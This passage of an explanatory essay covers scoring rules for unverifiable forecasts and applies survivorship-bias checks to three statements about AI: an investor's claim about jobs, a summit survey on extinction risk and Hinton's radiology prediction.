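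Brier scores also distinguish poorly between small probabilities, even for disasters that leave survivors. If an event happens, a forecast of 1% scores 0.98 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.998. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, therefore recommend a logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The same two forecasts then receive penalties of 4.6 and 6.9, and a forecast of zero receives an infinite penalty. But even a logarithmic score can't penalise an extinction forecast that was too low.

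Organisers can score forecasts of warning signs instead. If a panel thinks AI will cause severe disruption to office work by 2040, members can predict events that should come first, within a few years. This helps only if the warning signs are connected to the later outcome.

### Predicting other people's forecasts

Reciprocal scoring is a way to reward forecasts that nobody can check. Organisers divide accurate forecasters at random into two teams, and each member predicts the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes, and members learn their scores within days. If a member expects the other team to study the question carefully and reach the best available answer, her best strategy is to do the same.

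Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested this method on questions with verifiable answers. They randomly assigned some people to reciprocal scoring and others to ordinary scoring against real outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group with neither incentive. In a second study, superforecasters used reciprocal scoring to estimate how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19.

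The method can fail if members don't make an effort. Suppose three people win a prize only if they give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. If all three answer zero without research, none of them can gain by giving a different answer. Karger and colleagues argue that answering zero stops being a good strategy if everyone knows that at least one member will do the work and that careful research leads people to the same answer as each other.

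Private information is a harder problem, because a member who has seen worrying unpublished safety tests will score better by ignoring them if the other team doesn't know about them. Karger and colleagues propose large teams whose members share what they find. If each person has a 10% chance of discovering a fact, a team of 50 will miss it only about 0.5% of the time. But a large team doesn't help if the only people who know the fact have signed agreements not to reveal it.

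The most serious weakness is that both teams may share the same mistake. Suppose the best evidence puts a risk at 10%, but everyone who thought so has left the field and the remaining experts put it at 1%. Dividing those experts at random produces two teams that both say 1%, predict each other's forecasts almost perfectly and earn excellent scores. A panel recruited only from alarmed researchers could agree just as closely on 30%. Karger and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions.

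Putting former employees on one team and current employees on the other would reveal a difference in their views. But members would then earn prizes for predicting the other team's bias rather than for giving their own best estimates. So organisers should also ask every member for a direct, unscored forecast and publish these forecasts separately for each group.

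## Three statements checked from start to finish

Six questions are enough to check most statements about AI's future for survivorship bias. It is best to answer them in writing and in this order:

1. What exactly is the speaker claiming? Write it in one sentence, with any date and conditions.
2. What population does the claim cover? "Workers will adapt" could refer to today's workers or to their grandchildren.
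3. Who or what is in the sample, and how did they get into it?
4. Who or what is missing, and would including them make the result more reassuring or less?
5. What correction is possible? An old payroll, a national total or a count of dropouts may fill the gap. If nothing does, work out how different the missing cases would have to be to overturn the claim.
6. What remains of the claim?

The claim comes first because speakers often put a bold claim in the headline and defend a narrower one underneath.

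### A reassurance about jobs

David George, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, updates an argument by Marc Andreessen in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy* (2026). He rejects the claim that AI will cause "economy-wide, permanent unemployment". He would still be right if AI put millions of people out of work for ten years and the economy then recovered.

He concedes that AI will eliminate some tasks and shrink some roles, and that it is an "existential threat" to some jobs. He expects "painful transitions" and supports retraining. His claims also extend to what happened to particular people, for instance that travel agents who lost their jobs found work elsewhere. Those claims need different evidence from a claim about total employment.

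His main historical cases are these:

| Case | What George reports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | About a third of US jobs in the early 20th century and 2% in 2017, while output almost tripled | What happened to the farm workers themselves |
| Electrification | Almost 80% of manufacturing power by 1930, with faster productivity growth | Workers whom the reorganised factories no longer needed |
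| Spreadsheets | About 1 million fewer bookkeepers and 1.5 million more financial analysts | How many bookkeepers became analysts |
| Travel agencies | About half as many staff as in 2000, with better relative pay | The people who left |

The spreadsheet figures would be the same whether all or none of the million bookkeepers became analysts. George also writes that spreadsheets led to "an explosion of bookkeepers", which his own figures contradict.

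The travel agents are a clear case of survivorship bias. Their average weekly earnings rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025, and George concludes that the remaining agents "are doing better than ever". Suppose that in 2000 half of the agents earned 99% of the private-sector average and the other half earned 75%, averaging 87%. If the lower-paid half lost their jobs, the figure would rise to 99% even if nobody's pay rose relative to the private-sector average. Some agents' relative pay probably did rise, but we would need records that follow individuals to know how many.

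About the same share of Americans work now as in 2000, after adjusting for age, and George infers from this that the former agents found other jobs. But national figures can't show what happened to such a small group.

These gaps barely weaken his claim about permanent mass unemployment. National totals include everyone, so adding the telephone operators and handloom weavers to his list would show more hardship but not lasting mass unemployment. A more serious problem is that no past technology could do most of the new work it created. Tractors, for example, couldn't do the jobs that farmers' children found in shops and hospitals.

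George's economic argument doesn't depend on his choice of cases. He says people who expect mass unemployment commit the "lump-of-labor" fallacy of assuming a fixed amount of work to do. When something useful gets cheaper, people often use so much more of it that total spending on it rises, and they find new things to want. This is a good answer to anyone who counts the tasks AI can do and subtracts them from the number of jobs.

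However, the extra work may not go to people. George must also assume that people will stay better or cheaper than AI at enough of the new tasks. Economists sometimes defend that assumption with comparative advantage. If computing power is scarce, it is more profitable to use AI where it is most valuable and leave the rest to people. That could keep people in work, but it doesn't guarantee good wages. The economist Anton Korinek thinks building artificial general intelligence would make labour "optional for the economy" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*).

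George also quotes four recent studies in a16z's newsletter edition of the essay. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta found that more than 90% of firms reported no effect of AI on employment over three years. Census Bureau researchers found that about 5% of firms using AI had changed their headcount because of it, with increases and decreases almost equally common. The other two studies also found little change in total employment.

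This is his strongest evidence, and the national employment figures are consistent with it. But surveys of firms still miss companies that closed and people whom nobody hired. George acknowledges that entry-level jobs in exposed occupations have become harder to find, but suggests that the problem is fading. He says unemployment among young software engineers has returned to trend, "implying that laid off workers found jobs elsewhere". Unemployment would also fall if those workers had stopped looking for jobs, and payroll records up to June 2026 show the employment gap for young workers in exposed occupations still widening.

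George has a large stake in the subject. According to a16z's *David George*, he led the firm's growth-stage investments in OpenAI, the self-driving car company Waymo and the payments company Stripe, whose economist supplied the travel agent example. In January 2026 the firm announced it had raised over $15 billion, and Horowitz (2026), in *Why Are We Here?*, named AI as one of two technologies America had to win. Lichtenberg points out that fear of job losses could bring regulation and slow the sales of companies the firm owns shares in. He adds, correctly, that this doesn't make George wrong.

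A stake like this is a good reason to look for evidence that George left out. George writes that most new jobs since 1940 "didn't even exist in 1940". This kind of claim is based on *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024), which found that most people now work in job specialties introduced since 1940. George doesn't mention that, according to the paper's abstract, automation has reduced demand for labour more strongly over the last four decades, while the boost from technologies that help workers has not grown.

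To correct his history, a researcher could list every occupation that employed more than, say, 100,000 Americans in 1950, identify those that later lost half their jobs to technology, and track what happened to their workers. This would test his claim about individuals. The best available check on his claim about total employment is a forecast by economists with no obvious share in his firm's profits. Their median forecast is that more than half of adults will be in the labour force in 2050, even if AI advances rapidly.

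George therefore has good evidence that no earlier technology caused permanent mass unemployment and that AI had not caused it by May 2026. He has also shown that such unemployment doesn't follow merely from AI taking over many tasks. But he hasn't shown that it is a "complete fantasy", or that the people who lose their jobs will be all right.

### An alarm about extinction

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential security asked attendees how likely humanity was to go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100. Fifty-nine people let the organisers publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

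Half of these 59 people gave a figure of 25% or more for human extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause. This doesn't support a headline saying that experts see a one in four chance of AI wiping out humanity. The question didn't mention AI, so respondents could include nuclear war or an engineered disease. It also combined two outcomes that some of them saw very differently. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, and added that it might not make the future bad.

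The survey also covers a narrower group than "experts". The organisers describe the attendees as leaders and key thinkers in the communities working on existential risk and AI safety. To appear in the results, a person had to take up this work, get an invitation, attend, answer the survey and agree to publication. The organisers warn that the group is self-selected and that asking for consent adds another bias.

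The answers show how strong the selection was. None of the 59 gave a figure below 5%, although 42% of the AI researchers in the 2023 Expert Survey gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance. If the 59 had been drawn at random from researchers with those views, the chance that none would answer below 5% would be less than one in a trillion. The questions differ, but not by enough to explain the absence of low answers.

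Selection alone could produce the median. Suppose 15% of AI researchers put the risk at 25% or more. If those researchers were about six times as likely as others to be among the 59 respondents, half the respondents would give a figure that high. A ratio of six would be surprising in a general survey of researchers, but it is modest for a meeting about preventing existential catastrophe, because people who think the danger is negligible rarely work on preventing it.

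Most of the missing people would probably have lowered the figure. They include researchers who think advanced AI is far away, and specialists in present-day harms such as discrimination, who seldom attend this kind of event. But some readers of the results thought the summit also under-represented campaigners for a pause in AI development, who tend to be more worried than average. Including the people who withheld consent could have moved the median either way.

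Weighting can't correct the result for AI researchers in general, because there are no answers from anyone who puts the risk near zero. Even for the summit's attendees, the range of possible medians is wide unless we know how many answers are missing. If 100 people attended, the lowest possible median is 14% or less and the highest is 50% or more. A survey with a broader sampling frame is a better guide to what AI researchers think. One example is the Expert Survey, where the median was 5% for a similar question.

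The summit survey is still useful for learning what people in this field think and where they disagree. Their estimates of the danger differ by a factor of up to 19. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more effort to stop people from using AI to seize lasting power. The group as a whole leaned slightly towards less effort to stop AI systems from taking over by themselves, mainly because of those who expected advanced AI to arrive later. Some readers suspected that essays circulated before the summit had influenced these priorities, but the organisers thought many attendees had answered before reading the essays.

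Respondents also made a prediction that people can check. The median respondent gave an even chance that by 2033 AI would be able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. If that date looks far too early or too late by then, the error will be evidence about the group's judgement of AI progress, though not about extinction.

### A warning that people remember because it failed

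In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years. The longer quotation in MRI Questions' *Is the Singularity Near?* includes "It might be ten years", a qualification that many retellings omit.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was there when Hinton spoke, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over reading scans from his advice about training radiologists. The advice was wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that the number of American radiologists has grown by about 10% in ten years and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025.

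The prediction about scans is harder to score. Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that one model detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists as early as 2017. But most of the models she describes detect a single condition in one type of image, and accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from another hospital. Models may be becoming more general. In September 2026, the Chinese news site Sina reported that the journal *Science* had published a general-purpose medical imaging model from Alibaba. A coder could fairly mark the prediction as true in some tests but false in ordinary hospital work.

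Hinton's mistake came partly from a very small sample. In an interview for Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he said that his idea of a radiologist came from one former student, who didn't particularly like people and had taken a job only reading scans. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. Hinton also failed to foresee that cheaper readings would lead doctors to order more scans.

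He said in the same interview that he had made the prediction in a lecture, "and here we are talking about it today". The prediction has become a standard example in lists of failed warnings. R Street, a think tank that favours less regulation, lists it with alarming headlines from 2015 and 2016 and a bet that robots would cut American warehouse jobs to 450,000. Warehouse employment rose to about 1.8 million instead. Like Andreessen's list of moral panics, R Street's list contains only failures, so it can't show how often such forecasts fail.

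R Street also mentions better evidence. In 2013, researchers at Oxford estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. R Street says that most of the occupations the researchers considered most at risk have since grown. Because the researchers named those occupations in advance, checking what happened to all of them would be a fair test.

Others have treated Hinton's failed prediction as a general reassurance. Gans thinks it should increase confidence that AI won't displace people, since radiology was clearly at risk. He has a point, because Hinton named radiology before anyone knew the outcome. But radiology is only one occupation, and it is unusually protected. The US public health insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, and many malpractice insurers won't cover diagnoses made by software alone.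 The forum post *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* argues that such barriers make radiology a poor guide to other work. Hinton expects AI to replace call centre staff, because making calls cheaper to handle won't make customers complain much more often.

Even an occupation that survives may become harder to enter. In *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, O'Donnell and Jones (2026) suggest that AI may be taking over the routine work that beginners used to learn from. They run or support training programmes for beginners, so they too have a stake in the argument.

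Hinton has since revised his forecast. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he told the New York Times he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he now thinks he was off by a factor of about three, which would move his five-year deadline to about 2031. Anyone checking his record should treat this as a new forecast and judge the original by its own deadline, including the ten years he allowed as a possibility.

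### Comparing the verdicts

| Statement | What remains | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| George: AI won't cause permanent mass unemployment | Past technologies didn't, and totals so far show no sign of it | A lasting fall in employment while the economy grows, with AI doing most of the new work |
| Summit survey: a 25% risk before 2100 | The median view of 59 people concerned with existential risk | Similar answers from a random sample of AI researchers, with few refusals |
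| Hinton: stop training radiologists | AI reads some scans well, but the advice was wrong | A fall in demand for radiologists, which would support his revised forecast |

The checks weaken George's narrow claim less than they weaken the 25% figure as a measure of expert opinion, because national totals cover everyone, while the summit left out most AI researchers. This doesn't mean that optimists are generally right, since a person could agree with George about unemployment and still share the summit attendees' fears about extinction.

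The most likely mistake is correcting only the side you dislike. R Street says that journalists and academics gain from predicting doom, but doesn't ask what anyone gains from reassurance. A critic of the technology industry could just as easily dismiss George because of his investments and then quote the 25% without saying who attended the summit. One safeguard is to reverse the example and imagine that 59 people at a conference for AI investors had given a median risk estimate of 1%. Anyone who wouldn't accept that as the view of AI experts shouldn't accept the 25% either.

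Another mistake is to treat a correction to a survey as a correction to the risk. Even if 25% overstates what AI researchers believe, the risk itself could be that high, or far below the Expert Survey's median.

The consequences of being wrong can also easily influence a judgement about what is true. Lichtenberg warns that if governments trust optimists who turn out to be wrong, millions of displaced workers will depend on support that nobody built. R Street quotes the economist Stephen Lewarne's opposite worry, that preparing for the wrong shock can make it harder for workers to adapt. Both are reasons to think carefully about policy, but neither is evidence about how likely mass unemployment is.
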